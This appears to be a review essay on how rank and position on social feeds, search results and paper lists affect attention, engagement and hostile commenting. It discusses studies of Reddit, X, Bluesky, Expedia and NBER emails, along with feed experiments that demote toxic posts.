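In June 2018 Reddit added a News tab to its iPhone app, next to the home feed and r/popular tabs. It showed popular posts from a chosen set of news communities, in the same order for everyone. Android users did not get the tab, though Reddit said at the time that they would. In *News Feeds and User Engagement*, Moehring (2022) used difference-in-differences, as in the GitHub study, with Android users as the controls for iPhone users.

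The April draft reports a relatively larger increase in low-quality engagement, but the August draft from the same year finds that the new comments were similar in quality to the old ones. Several things changed between the two drafts.

| | April 2022 draft | August 2022 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up after launch | 12 months | 6 months |
| iPhone users | 19,127 | 12,419 |
| Android users | 18,274 | 13,710 |
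| Measures of quality | Votes | Votes, length and sentiment |
| Rise in the chance of posting in the politics category | 19.6% | 21.8% |
| Verdict on quality | Larger relative rise in low-quality posting | No meaningful difference |

The public data don't include what phone a person uses, so Moehring inferred it from posts in r/RedditMobile, where people report problems with the app and usually name their device. In April, if a commenter had not named a device, Moehring assigned them the device from the post they were replying to, so an Android user who helped an iPhone user would count as an iPhone user. In August, Moehring dropped this rule and also removed people whose device was known only from posts about the News tab. The number of people who seemed to have both kinds of phone fell from 1,579 to 247, which suggests the new classification was more accurate. The changes also shrank the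 sample by 30%.

The follow-up was shorter because Reddit kept updating its apps, which made it less safe over time to assume that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. The shorter period probably does not explain the new conclusion, because Moehring reports similar results over a full year, except for a rise in Android users' posts outside the news communities.

The April draft counts a comment as low-quality if it received more downvotes than upvotes. It finds that the share of iPhone users with at least one such comment in the politics category rose by 36.0%, while the share posting anything there rose by 19.6%. Its main text compares these percentages without reporting a statistical test of the difference. In the August draft, low-quality posting still rose more in relative terms than high-quality posting, whether quality was measured by votes or by length, but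 Moehring could not distinguish the two rises statistically. The August conclusion is therefore better supported than the April one, but it rests on a failure to find a difference in a smaller sample, which is weaker than evidence that there was no difference.

Both drafts also count people who wrote at least one low-quality comment in a month, rather than the number of such comments or their share of all comments. Suppose 5% of everybody's comments get voted down. Someone who writes one comment has a 5% chance of being counted, and someone who writes five has a 23% chance. If the tab led people to comment more often, the low-quality count would rise faster than the number of people posting, even if the share of comments voted down stayed the same. The high-quality count has much less room to grow this way, because 96% of those who posted in the politics category in the April sample already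 had at least one well-received comment, while only 35% had a badly received one. This effect alone could produce a gap like the one in the April draft.

Votes are also an awkward measure because the tab brought in readers as well as writers, and readers vote. A larger and less sympathetic audience might vote down a comment that regulars would have ignored. An earlier version, Moehring's February 2022 MIT thesis, also relies on votes and reaches the same conclusion as the April draft.

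The finding that the tab increased commenting is firmer. iPhone and Android users had followed similar trends in the year before the launch. The American midterm elections fell within the follow-up period, but they are unlikely to explain the increase, because political communities outside the tab showed no effect. The sample is not typical, though, because anyone who posts in a forum about Reddit's app is a committed user, and the effects were larger for people who had already been commenting before the launch.

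### Papers in arbitrary order

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, sends out a weekly email that lists new working papers in effectively random order. In *It's Good to be First*, Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2015) used this email to measure the effect of a paper's position. In the version published in 2017, they found that people were about 30% more likely to view, download and later cite the first paper on the list. They think readers short of time skim the first few titles and stop.

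According to the 2015 version, a lower place on the list reduced views and downloads but not citations. The citation advantage may therefore belong only to first place. Much of the advantage on Reddit's front pages also belongs to first place. The last paper on the list also gained views, downloads and citations. Readers who start at the top and stop partway would not produce that gain. In an article for VoxEU, an economics site, the researchers suggested randomising the order of such lists or designing it with the bias in mind.

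Novarese and Wilson (2013), in *Being in the Right Place*, randomised the order of papers in similar email alerts themselves. Papers in the top position again attracted a disproportionate share of downloads. Their tests rejected the ideas that readers take the top position as a signal of quality and that they tire as they go down the list. This contrasts with the finding that people trust Google's ranking. Economists presumably know that an email alert does not put the best papers first, whereas users of a trending feed have good reason to think that the top post is popular.

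The order of the daily announcements on arXiv, a site where scientists post papers before publication, looks just as arbitrary, but authors can influence it. arXiv lists papers in the order they were submitted after a daily deadline, so authors can aim for the top slot by submitting just after the deadline, and may do so for their best work. Dietrich (2008) calls this self-promotion and distinguishes it from visibility, the benefit of being at the top. He used submission times to separate highly placed astrophysics papers whose authors had apparently aimed for the slot from those that had landed there by chance, and found evidence of both effects.

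In later figures for the astrophysics list, papers in first place had a median citation count 83% higher than papers further down, while those there by accident had an advantage of 44%. The two advantages were 50% and 38% in one branch of theoretical high-energy physics, and 100% and 71% in another. A study that ignored authors' motives would have overstated the effect of visibility in all three fields, and nearly doubled it in astrophysics. Some self-promotion may remain in the smaller figures, because a paper whose author aimed for the top but submitted a little late would be counted as accidental.

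The recorded position may not be the position a reader sees. Haque and Ginsparg (2010), in *Last but not Least*, found that papers near the end of the daily list also gained readers and citations. Many people read the list on a web page that shows it in reverse, with the last paper at the top, including roughly 85% of web readers in computer science and 75% in mathematics. Reddit has the same complication on a smaller scale, because users can re-sort a community's page by newest, most votes or most controversial. Moehring's estimates assume that a post's place in those other orders stays the same while its place in the default order changes.

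The list studies are good evidence that position affects attention, even among experts who are looking for something specific. They don't help much in estimating the size of the effect on a social feed, because a citation years later is very different from a comment within 20 minutes. Citing a paper takes far more effort, and citations can lead to more citations, since researchers find papers through other papers that cite them.

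### Undesired comments at the cutoff

None of these studies has measured how rank affects the number or share of undesired comments. The News tab study comes closest, using downvotes and sentiment as proxies for them. Moehring's later paper on Reddit's ranking also discusses the tone of comments, but that part does not use the discontinuity directly. It extends the two-step model of commenting so that people's taste for an article also affects how negative their comments are.

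In that model, a ranking designed to maximise engagement slightly raised the share of negative comments for the average user because it changed which articles people saw. The model cannot show whether the same article attracts nastier comments at a higher rank, because it assumes that rank has no such effect. Negative sentiment is also a loose proxy for toxicity, with a correlation of only 0.18 between the two in Moehring's data.

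The same data could address the question directly. The archive contains the text of each comment, so a researcher could run a toxicity classifier on the comments that followed each near-tie and look for a jump at zero in the number and share of toxic comments. The estimate for the number would be rough, because the interval for all comments at the top slot already runs from 9% to 89%. The share might be easier to estimate precisely, because much of the noise comes from how busy a thread is, which affects toxic and harmless comments alike and largely cancels out in a ratio.

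Even a precise answer would cover only a narrow case. A post that moves from second to first on its own community's page is still seen mostly by that community's members, not by the outsiders that r/popular brings. Comparing near-tied posts there could show that the share stays the same as the audience grows, but it wouldn't test what happens when outsiders arrive.

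## Experiments that randomise position

The near-tie method depends on chance putting two posts almost level. In an experiment, researchers randomise the order themselves, so a post's rank is unrelated to its appeal. This removes selection bias, and researchers don't need to know the platform's ranking formula.

### Shuffling, swapping and rotating

The most thorough method is to shuffle the whole list separately for each visitor. Lerman and Hogg (2014), in *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*, did this with 100 science stories. They asked paid participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to recommend the stories they found interesting. A story at the top got about five times as much attention as one lower down. Attention rose slightly at the end of the list, as it did in the NBER's email, perhaps because some participants wanted to look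 as if they had read everything.

Shuffling also lets researchers separate a story's appeal from the effect of its position. In *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, Hogg and Lerman (2014) used a version of the two-step model that multiplies a story's appeal by the visibility of its position. No analysis can separate these two factors if a story appears at only one position. Shuffling puts every story at many positions, so researchers can estimate both. The estimates are relative, and Hogg and Lerman fixed the scale by setting the visibility of the top position to 1.

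A full shuffle on a live site puts dull posts at the top, and visitors may leave. Tossing a coin to decide which of two neighbouring posts goes first, as in the example of the heated and calm posts, disrupts the feed far less, but it compares only adjacent ranks. To compare rank 1 with rank 10, a researcher has to combine nine such comparisons, and their errors accumulate.

Rotation is a compromise in which the researcher arranges a fixed set of posts in a circle and starts the list at a different point for each group of viewers. Ten posts can appear in 3,628,800 orders but have only ten rotations, and across those ten each post appears exactly once at every rank. Posts also mostly keep the same neighbours, which limits the effect of competition from nearby posts. The disadvantage is that a given post at rank 4 always has the same three posts above it. If one of them is unusually gripping,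 it always draws attention away from the same posts below it, so the results depend somewhat on the circles the researchers happened to use.

### Ten r/popular posts at ten ranks

Outsiders cannot reorder r/popular, so Chan, Saha and two colleagues, who also audited the feed, used screenshots for the experiment in *The Ranking Effect* (2025). They saved the top ten posts every two hours in the second half of July 2025, then picked five of these sets at random, for a total of 50 posts from 36 communities. For each set they made 20 screenshots, showing each of the ten rotations once with vote and comment counts and once without.

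In August 2025, 585 American adults who had used Reddit before took part through Prolific, a site that recruits paid participants. Each saw three of the five sets, with the counts shown on all of their screenshots or on none. They had two minutes per screen to choose one to three posts they would like to read more about.

The table gives the number of times participants chose a post at each rank and the change in the odds of choosing a post compared with rank 1, with 95% intervals in brackets.

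| Rank | Times chosen | Change in odds, counts hidden | Change in odds, counts shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 628 | – | – |
| 2 | 510 | −22% (−36 to −4) | −24% (−48 to +11) |
| 3 | 506 | −17% (−32 to +2) | −29% (−52 to +3) |
| 4 | 545 | −7% (−23 to +14) | −23% (−47 to +13) |
| 5 | 488 | −28% (−41 to −11) | −26% (−49 to +8) |
| 6 | 456 | −36% (−48 to −22) | −35% (−56 to −6) |
| 7 | 391 | −40% (−52 to −27) | −53% (−68 to −32) |
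| 8 | 397 | −47% (−57 to −34) | −44% (−62 to −18) |
| 9 | 386 | −48% (−57 to −35) | −46% (−63 to −21) |
| 10 | 426 | −40% (−51 to −26) | −40% (−60 to −14) |

The odds of a post being chosen were about 40% lower in the lower half of the screen than at rank 1. The abstract calls this "about 40% less engagement", which slightly overstates the drop because odds fall faster than the number of choices. Posts at ranks 6 to 10 averaged 411 choices each, 35% fewer than at rank 1. Rank 1 drew 23% more choices than rank 2. This gap is smaller than Moehring's estimate of 44% for comments, but well within that estimate's margin of error.

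The decline was uneven near the top, where rank 4 did better than ranks 2 and 3. When Chan and colleagues fitted a model that assumed a steady decline, each step down in rank lowered the odds by 6.6%, whether or not the counts were visible.

Moving a post from the lower half of the screen to the top raises its odds by about two-thirds (1 / 0.6 = 1.67). That is more than the 40% higher odds for posts on a topic the participant had named as an interest, but less than the 110% higher odds for posts from a community the participant regularly visited.

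Yet only 27 of the 585 participants (4.6%) ticked position when asked how they had chosen, while 94.0% ticked content and 30.4% ticked the community. Chan and colleagues infer from this that rank steers people without their knowing it. They may be right, but the answers could also be accurate. Someone who reads down from the top and picks the first three posts that appeal to them has chosen by content, even though position determined which posts they considered. People can't easily report on the posts they hardly looked at.

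After choosing, participants rated six posts from each screen, including their choices and a random selection of the rest. They scored each post out of five for how relevant it felt, how exaggerated or misleading it seemed, and how well made it was. Rank had no significant effect on any of these scores. The ratings were sensitive enough to detect other effects, since interest in the topic raised perceived relevance by about half a point.

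The way posts were selected for rating makes this null result a little more convincing. Participants rated every post they had chosen but fewer than half of the others, so a post at rank 1 was more likely to be rated by people who liked it enough to choose it. This would raise the ratings of high-ranked posts even if rank had no effect on opinion. However, each post appeared in a pop-up window during the rating, so participants may no longer have had its rank in mind.

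The result for visible counts is much less informative. Showing them raised the odds of a choice by an estimated 14%, but the interval runs from −23% to +63%, which is compatible with a moderate effect in either direction. Most of the posts already had tens of thousands of votes, so participants had little reason to prefer one to another based on the counts.

### What ten screenshots leave out

The limit of three choices may exaggerate the effect of rank. Participants chose 2.7 posts per screen on average, so most of them used all three choices, and anyone who did so near the top could not choose a post further down. The limit also nearly fixes the total number of choices, so any extra choices one post gets come mostly from other posts. The results therefore can't show whether a different order would make people engage more overall.

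Other features of the task probably lead it to underestimate the effect. Participants were paid to look at sets of only ten posts, and spent a median of 55 seconds on each set, while somebody scrolling r/popular on a phone can leave after the second post. The audit's sharpest drop in commenting came after rank 80, far below any post in the screenshots.

The screenshots were also static, so videos appeared as single frames and galleries as their first image, although only one participant mentioned that information was missing. Nobody could vote or comment, so the experiment provides no evidence about the number or share of undesired comments. Chan and colleagues randomly assigned participants to each order, so a post had a similar audience in every position. On Reddit, a post that climbs r/popular may reach a different audience.

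### Attention or judgement

Rank could lead people to choose a post in at least three ways, only the first of which fits the two-step model. First, a post near the top takes less effort to notice and reach. Second, people may click on a high-ranked post because they expect it to be good. Third, the rank may affect their opinion of the post once they have read it.

The best-known evidence for expectation is a study that found Google users trusted the ranking. *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005; many papers cite the 2017 reprint) tracked students' eyes while they used Google to answer ten questions. The students looked at the first two results almost equally often but clicked on the first far more. Effort could hardly explain that gap, so the researchers secretly swapped the top two results for some participants and asked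 separate judges which result looked more relevant.

On 50 of the pages with swapped results, the judges rated the top two equally relevant. Participants clicked only the upper result on 11 of these pages and only the lower one on 3. When the upper result was more relevant, the counts were 15 and 1. When the lower result was more relevant, they were still 10 for the upper and 7 for the lower. If participants had chosen by relevance alone, they should have picked the better result equally often in either position.

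However, only 16 people in this phase had usable eye-tracking data, five of them in the swapped condition, and the significance test treats repeated searches by the same person as independent. Participants also didn't follow the ranking blindly. When Joachims and colleagues reversed all ten results for another group, the average rank of a clicked result moved down from 2.66 to 4.03.

A much larger experiment points towards effort. Between November 2012 and June 2013, the travel site Expedia showed some customers hotels in random order and others its usual ranking. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) analysed 166,036 searches, about a third of them with the random order. Hotels in the first five positions were 6.2 percentage points more likely to be clicked than those at position 21 or below, and hotels in positions 6 to 10 were 2.7 points more likely.

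Once customers had clicked on a hotel, its position made no detectable difference to whether they booked it. The estimated gap in booking rates between the first five positions and the lowest ones was 0.01 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.55 points either way. The average booking rate after a click was 6.7%, so position is unlikely to change that rate by more than about a twelfth.

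Under Expedia's own ranking, by contrast, hotels near the top got more clicks and more bookings per click. The site had put the better hotels first, but an analyst with only those data could easily and mistakenly conclude that a high rank persuades people to buy. Expedia released only searches with at least one click and over-represented those that ended in a booking, so Ursu compares only the direction of the effects under the two rankings.

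Even in the randomised data, comparing booking rates among clicked hotels has a weakness, because Expedia randomised the hotels' positions but not who clicked on them. If reaching position 25 takes effort, the people who click there may be especially keen on that hotel, and so more likely to book it. A high rank could then have a small persuasive effect even if booking rates were equal across positions. Ursu's regressions adjust for the price, stars and other visible features of the hotels, but not for how keen the customers were.

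To separate effort from expectation, Ursu used advertisements for unnamed discount hotels, which Expedia placed at fixed positions such as the fifth. An advertisement there pushes the fifth-ranked hotel down to sixth place on the page without changing its rank. Customers clicked on the displaced hotel less often, which Ursu attributes to effort. That follows only if customers did not count the advertisement when they judged how highly Expedia had ranked the hotel, and some may have taken a lower place on the page as a sign of a worse hotel. The 2018 journal version of *The Power of Rankings* reaches the same conclusion but estimates the average effect of position at $1.92, down from $2.64 in the dissertation.

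Even a perfectly random order leaves this question open if users aren't told about it, because people who have learned that a site puts good things first will go on behaving as if it does. Fong, Natan and Pantle (2024), in *Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings*, tested this with 961 participants, who searched lists of ten invented products for the one worth the most points. Part of each product's value was visible, and participants had to give up a point to uncover the rest. Two groups saw a random order, but only one was told it was random. A third group was also told nothing about the order, but its lists tended to have products with a high hidden value near the top.

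Participants favoured the top even when they knew the order was random, which only effort or habits of attention can explain. On average, moving a product down one place in a random list reduced its chance of a click as much as taking 0.3 points off its visible value. When the order was informative, the same move was equivalent to losing 0.55 points, so learned expectations accounted for nearly half of that effect. In a second experiment, Fong and colleagues switched from an informative order to a random one without telling participants, and the stronger preference for the top persisted for several rounds.

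This makes the r/popular experiment harder to interpret. Participants already knew Reddit and saw what looked like an ordinary r/popular page, so some of the 40% could come from a belief that Reddit puts the best posts first. The ratings can't show whether it did, because they measure what people think of a post after considering it. Someone may click on the top post expecting it to be good and then decide it isn't.

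The studies therefore disagree less than they appear to. None of the experiments that changed only position provides good evidence that rank alters people's opinion of something they have examined. Effort and attention matter in all of them. Expectation seems to matter where users have learned that the order is informative and can't judge an item without opening it, as with search results. Expectation probably matters less on r/popular, where readers can judge a joke or a photograph at a glance and the posts differ so much that calling one the "best" doesn't mean much.

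Rank could change the undesired share even with the same audience, by changing how readers feel about a post. The ratings in *The Ranking Effect* show no sign of this, but people rate a post's quality and insult its author for different reasons.

### Votes that readers can see

On most trending feeds, high-ranked posts also display large vote counts. Those counts could also influence readers, so attributing all of the top posts' advantage to position may wrongly include the effect of the counts.

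In 2013, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor separated the effect of a comment's visible score from that of its position by adding single random votes to comments on a social news site. The site ordered comments only by time, unlike Reddit, which ranks them by score (Glenski and Weninger, 2016, *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*). The added vote therefore changed the score that readers saw but not the comment's position. A single upvote significantly raised the final score, while a single downvote had little lasting effect. Readers evidently treated an earlier upvote as a reason to upvote the comment themselves.

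Hogg and Lerman directly compared the influence of position with that of visible votes. They used the shuffled lists to estimate each story's appeal and each position's visibility. They then showed other participants the number of earlier votes, and compared the actual votes with those the model predicted from appeal and position. Relative to that prediction, stories in the top quarter of the range of displayed counts got about twice as many votes as those in the bottom quarter. The corresponding ratio was about three for appeal and four for position. By this measure, visible votes mattered roughly half as much as either appeal or position.

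The counts also seemed to change how people judged stories. Participants who opened a story to read it in full recommended it 50% of the time without counts and 66% of the time with them. They also opened fewer stories when counts were visible, so they might have opened better ones. Hogg and Lerman checked this by comparing the same story with and without counts, and the difference remained. But this comparison can't rule out that the people who still opened a given story may have been keener on it to begin with.

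Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, came to a different conclusion about a music site with 14,000 users, where information about other people's downloads affected which songs people sampled but not which of those songs they went on to download. Hogg and Lerman suggest that the results differ because the music listeners were choosing songs for themselves, while their own participants were recommending stories to other people, a task in which popularity is more relevant. Voting on Reddit is closer to recommending, and opening a thread is closer to sampling. The null result for counts on r/popular, where participants were choosing what to read, therefore does not show how the same counts affect voting.

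### How small leads grow

When votes determine rank, a small early lead can grow into a large one. Suppose two equally appealing posts start with no votes on a feed that ranks by total votes, and a single chance vote puts one of them first. The post at rank 1 then gets 14 votes every ten minutes, and the post at rank 2 gets 10. After an hour the leader has 85 votes and the other has 60. The lead has grown from one vote to 25, although the effect of position has been 40% throughout. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage.

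An early lead can also stop a better post from rising. If a post with 30% more appeal arrives at rank 2, it gets 13 votes every ten minutes while the leader gets 14, so it never catches up. At rank 1 it would have got 18. A newcomer can overtake on this feed only if its advantage in appeal is greater than the leader's advantage in position. Feeds like r/popular lower posts as they age, which limits how long an early lead can last.

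Lerman and Hogg observed this kind of lock-in in their experiment with science stories. When they ordered the stories by votes so far, the order had almost stopped changing after about 50 participants. They ran this version twice, with separate groups and the same starting order. Among the most appealing quarter of the stories, votes in the two runs had no detectable correlation. Participants couldn't see the vote counts, so position alone was enough to make the results diverge.

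The classic demonstration is an online music market that Salganik, Dodds and Watts created in 2006 with unknown songs by unknown bands. As *Transient dynamics in trial-offer markets with social influence* describes it, one group saw the songs in random order without download counts. The other participants were split into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts, and saw those counts with the most downloaded songs first. Different songs became hits in different worlds. The ranked worlds differed from the random list in both the order and the visible counts, so this comparison can't show how much each contributed.

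Glenski and Weninger tested how a single vote affects a Reddit post's final score. From September 2013 to January 2014, their program randomly gave new posts one upvote, one downvote or nothing, and recorded their scores four days later. Across 93,019 posts, the upvote raised the final score by 11.02% on average, not counting the vote itself, and the downvote lowered it by 5.15%. Posts given the upvote were 24.6% more likely to reach a score of 2,000, but this figure is rough because so few posts score that high.

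The "hot" formula that Reddit published at the time gave early votes extra weight, which helps explain why one vote could matter so much. Delaying the program's vote by up to an hour made little difference. This may be because many posts still had almost no votes an hour after submission, since at least half finished with a score of 2 or less.

Glenski and Weninger think the upvote worked mainly by making posts more visible. Their design can't confirm this, because the vote changed both the post's rank and the number beside it. The experiment on time-ordered comments shows that the number alone can have an effect. Their parallel test on Reddit comments gave nearly the reverse of the earlier result. A random upvote had no clear effect, while a random downvote cut the final score by 37.4%, possibly because in long threads it pushed comments below the 200 that Reddit displayed by default.

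Ranking by popularity isn't always harmful, because early votes carry some information about what people like. *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* simulates a simplified market. A moderate preference for popular items raised the average quality of what people consumed when looking further down the list took a little effort, but too strong a preference lowered it.

The r/popular experiment prevented this feedback by using screenshots, so no participant's choice could move a post for the next participant. The 40% difference in odds therefore estimates the immediate effect. Over a day on the live feed, the total gain could be several times larger, or much smaller if the post soon drops out of sight.

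## Experiments that move hostile and toxic posts

A position experiment places the same post at different ranks. Other experiments change which posts appear at each rank, by moving hostile posts down the feed, hiding them, or replacing the whole feed. These experiments can show how seeing more or less hostile content affects people, but not whether a high rank worsens the replies to a given post, because they never compare that post's replies at two ranks.

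A small extension of the two-step model makes the difference clear. For one visit to a feed:

hostile posts seen = sum over all ranks r of (chance that the user sees rank r × chance that rank r holds a hostile post)

Position experiments are mainly about the first factor. Moving hostile posts changes the second.

These experiments also randomise readers rather than posts. If researchers move an angry post down the feeds of a few hundred participants, everybody else still sees it in its usual place, so the thread under it hardly changes. The researchers can measure what the participants see, click, write and feel, but not how the thread would have developed if the post had ranked lower for everyone.

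### What the researchers changed

Several teams have altered real feeds with a browser extension, a small program that edits a web page before the user sees it. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that used one to change the For You feed on X during the 2024 US election campaign. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence, and the researchers treated a post as hostile if it showed at least four. One experiment moved hostile posts far down the feed for a randomly chosen group. The other inserted extra hostile posts, taken from other participants' feeds and matched to the reader's politics. *Science* published the final version of the paper in 2025.

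*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings against the platforms' own. Only one directly lowers hostile content. It scores posts and comments with Perspective, a toxicity classifier, then raises those that show qualities such as curiosity and compassion and lowers those with insults, identity attacks or moral outrage. Another raises the constructive posts without penalising the rest. The other three add new material: posts that contradict stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans, posts that a language model predicts both parties' supporters will value, and news from 95 credible outlets.

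Hiding posts is a blunter method than moving them. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) hid every post or comment with a toxicity score above 0.3. A score of 0.3 means that roughly three in ten people would call the text toxic. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) used almost the same method in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* to study anxiety and depression. They also had a control group whose extension hid posts at random, to separate the effect of losing toxic posts from the effect of losing any posts.

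Other experiments compare whole feeds. William Brady and colleagues built three feeds on Bluesky for *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), published in *Nature*. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed the newest first. The third, "diversified" feed started from the engagement ranking but moved political posts down if they were probably toxic or came from very frequent posters. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid people to use either X's algorithmic For You feed or its chronological Following feed.

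| | Participants analysed | Where and when | Length of treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 | X, 2024 | 7 days |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25 | up to 6 months |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | 742 | Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, 2022 | 6 weeks |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues | 664 | Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024 and 2025 | 6 weeks |
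| Brady and colleagues | 2,000 | Bluesky, 2024 | 8 weeks |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 | X, 2023 | 7 weeks |

Two earlier studies also compared whole feeds. In one, academics working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed during the 2020 US election. In the other, researchers asked 806 Twitter users about the top tweets in both timelines, one tweet at a time. Efstratiou and colleagues later reanalysed those timelines.

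### How much hostile content people saw

At the start of the X experiment, hostile political posts made up about 11% of what participants saw, or roughly 17 posts a day. Moving them down cut exposure by 91% relative to the control group. Participants could still reach these posts by scrolling far enough, so the drop illustrates how strongly position affects whether people see a post.

Toxicity is concentrated in a small part of the feed. In the 2022 experiment, the extension hid only 6.6% of posts and comments, but this lowered the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%. The platforms kept serving treated users as much toxic material as before, so their algorithms evidently didn't adapt to the filter.

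The engagement ranking on Bluesky, by contrast, showed people roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more afterwards, according to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives the increase in political posts after the election as 57.3%, so the higher figure presumably describes outrage.

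The diversified feed showed fewer toxic posts than the engagement feed. Its design lowers the rank of political posts that a classifier labels toxic, so some of the reduction was built in, although Kellogg Insight describes it as happening without anyone telling the algorithm to moderate content. One of *Nature*'s referees made a similar objection to the plan, saying that testing what the feeds contained was close to checking that the algorithms worked as intended. The researchers also wrote the engagement feed themselves to resemble the rankings of large platforms, and the resemblance may be imperfect.

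On several platforms, ranking by engagement has shown people more hostile material than a chronological feed. Of the political tweets that Twitter's real algorithm chose for the 806 users, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological timeline. According to Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' summary of the 2020 study, Facebook's and Instagram's algorithms also increased exposure to uncivil content.

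This result bears on whether ranking algorithms favour undesirable content, and it appears to differ from the r/popular audit's finding that the undesired share of recent comments had little effect on a post's rank. The two results are compatible because the audit measured hostility in the comments under a post, while these experiments measured it in the posts themselves. The experiments also studied personalised feeds, unlike the audit.

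The chronological feed is a convenient baseline, but it over-represents people who post very often, and Brady and colleagues cite evidence that such people tend to be more politically extreme. A ranked feed could therefore look mild by comparison and still be more hostile than what a typical user would write.

### Clicks, likes and time spent

If hostile posts attract engagement, removing them should make people use a platform less, and in the 2022 experiment it did. An engagement index combining time, posts, reactions, clicks and advertisements fell by 0.054 standard deviations. Facebook users saw 27% fewer advertisements. Participants also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other websites that the extension didn't filter, mostly social media such as Reddit.

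The change in active time varied by platform, and it varied again in the later experiment with five alternative rankings:

| Change in minutes per day | Hiding toxic content, 2022 | Five alternative rankings combined, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | −1.3 | −0.37 |
| Twitter/X | −0.4 (not significant) | +0.32 |
| YouTube | −0.6 | – |
| Reddit | – | −0.20 |

The Twitter estimates in the two columns differ, but the 2022 estimate is so imprecise that its 95% interval, about −2.3 to +1.6 minutes, includes the later one. The Facebook estimates agree on the direction of the effect. Stray and colleagues conclude from the gain on X that a platform's existing ranking doesn't always maximise the time users spend there, so a healthier feed need not reduce it. However, the ranking that favoured posts with appeal to both parties did reduce time on X.

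Part of the 2022 drop could have come from seeing fewer posts rather than fewer toxic ones, because the control group had no posts hidden. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues argue against this, noting that people on Facebook scrolled through less material even when hidden items were counted. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 participants, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, which the researchers attribute to curiosity.

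On X, however, hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, although both got more than non-political posts. The two findings may reflect different actions, since someone can open a thread to read an argument without wanting to like or repost the post that started it.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on reposts, likes or time spent, and they infer that any real effect would be small. Their figures don't justify much confidence in that inference for reposts. When the researchers moved hostile posts down, participants reposted 0.46% of what they saw, which was 38% lower than the control group's 0.74%. When the researchers added hostile posts, the rate was 1.07%, more than double the 0.52% among controls. Both differences could be due to chance, but if even a doubling isn't statistically significant, the results can't rule out a sizeable effect.

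People may also engage with posts they would rather not see. The 806 Twitter users were less keen to see the political tweets the algorithm picked than those in their chronological timelines. On Bluesky, people with the diversified feed reported enjoying the platform more after the election than people with the engagement feed. The five alternative rankings slightly worsened users' experiences overall, by 0.038 standard deviations, but most of this came from the rankings that inserted news and stereotype-defying posts. The ranking that moved toxic posts down did not significantly worsen users' experiences.

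### Whether people became more hostile themselves

A person's own comments are the outcome closest to the question about rank and behaviour. When the extension hid toxic content in 2022, the average toxicity of what participants wrote fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. This average is closer to the share of undesired comments than to their number, because it doesn't measure how much participants wrote. The drop is consistent with the experiment in *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, where a hostile start to a discussion led to more trolling.

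The extension never touched participants' own posts, but it hid posts they might have argued with. People who answer insults with insults had fewer to answer, so part of the fall could reflect fewer fights to join rather than a change in manners. The researchers left likes and retweets out of the measure for a related reason, since participants couldn't like or share hidden posts. A moderator would welcome the result either way, but only a change in manners would lead us to expect better behaviour in an unfiltered thread.

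The Bluesky experiment found no significant change in what people posted, liked or shared. However, hardly anyone engaged with toxic posts under any of the feeds, which weakens the test. Behaviour that is already rare is hard to reduce, and an increase would have to be large to be detectable among 2,000 people. The change in exposure was probably smaller too. In a pilot simulation, the engagement ranking raised the toxic proportion of the feed from 2.9% to 4.3%, an increase of about half but only 1.4 posts in every hundred.

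On X, participants posted and replied about equally often whichever feed they had, but the main results don't cover the tone of what they wrote. Stray and colleagues collected 1.2 million of their participants' posts and comments and intend to analyse the individual rankings in later papers. These data include Reddit, so they could allow a much larger test of whether reading hostile posts makes people's own writing more hostile.

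If toxicity does spread, a feed could raise the undesired share across a whole site by filling its top ranks with hostile posts, without any position effect on that share. People who read those posts would then behave a little worse everywhere. The 2022 result doesn't imply that moving one post to rank 1 would make its replies noticeably nastier. That experiment removed most of the toxicity on three platforms for six weeks, whereas changing one post's rank alters a single item among the dozens a reader might see.

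### Feelings about the other party

Most of these researchers were more interested in affective polarisation, which is dislike of people who support the opposing party. The usual measure is a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

After a week with fewer hostile posts, participants on X felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than the control group did (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06). Participants shown more hostile posts for a week felt 2.48 degrees colder than their control group (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues describe the two effects as symmetric, but one treatment cut exposure by 91% while the other raised it by only 23%. If feelings changed in proportion to exposure, the reduction should have had about four times the effect of the increase. Perhaps the inserted posts were unusually provocative, or the first few hostile posts of the day have most of the effect.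 The intervals are also wide enough for the true effects to differ severalfold.

Participants also reported their mood in surveys inside the feed, moments after scrolling. Anger fell by about 5 points out of 100 when they saw fewer hostile posts and rose by about 5 when they saw more. The emotions they recalled at the end did not differ significantly, so this effect probably fades quickly.

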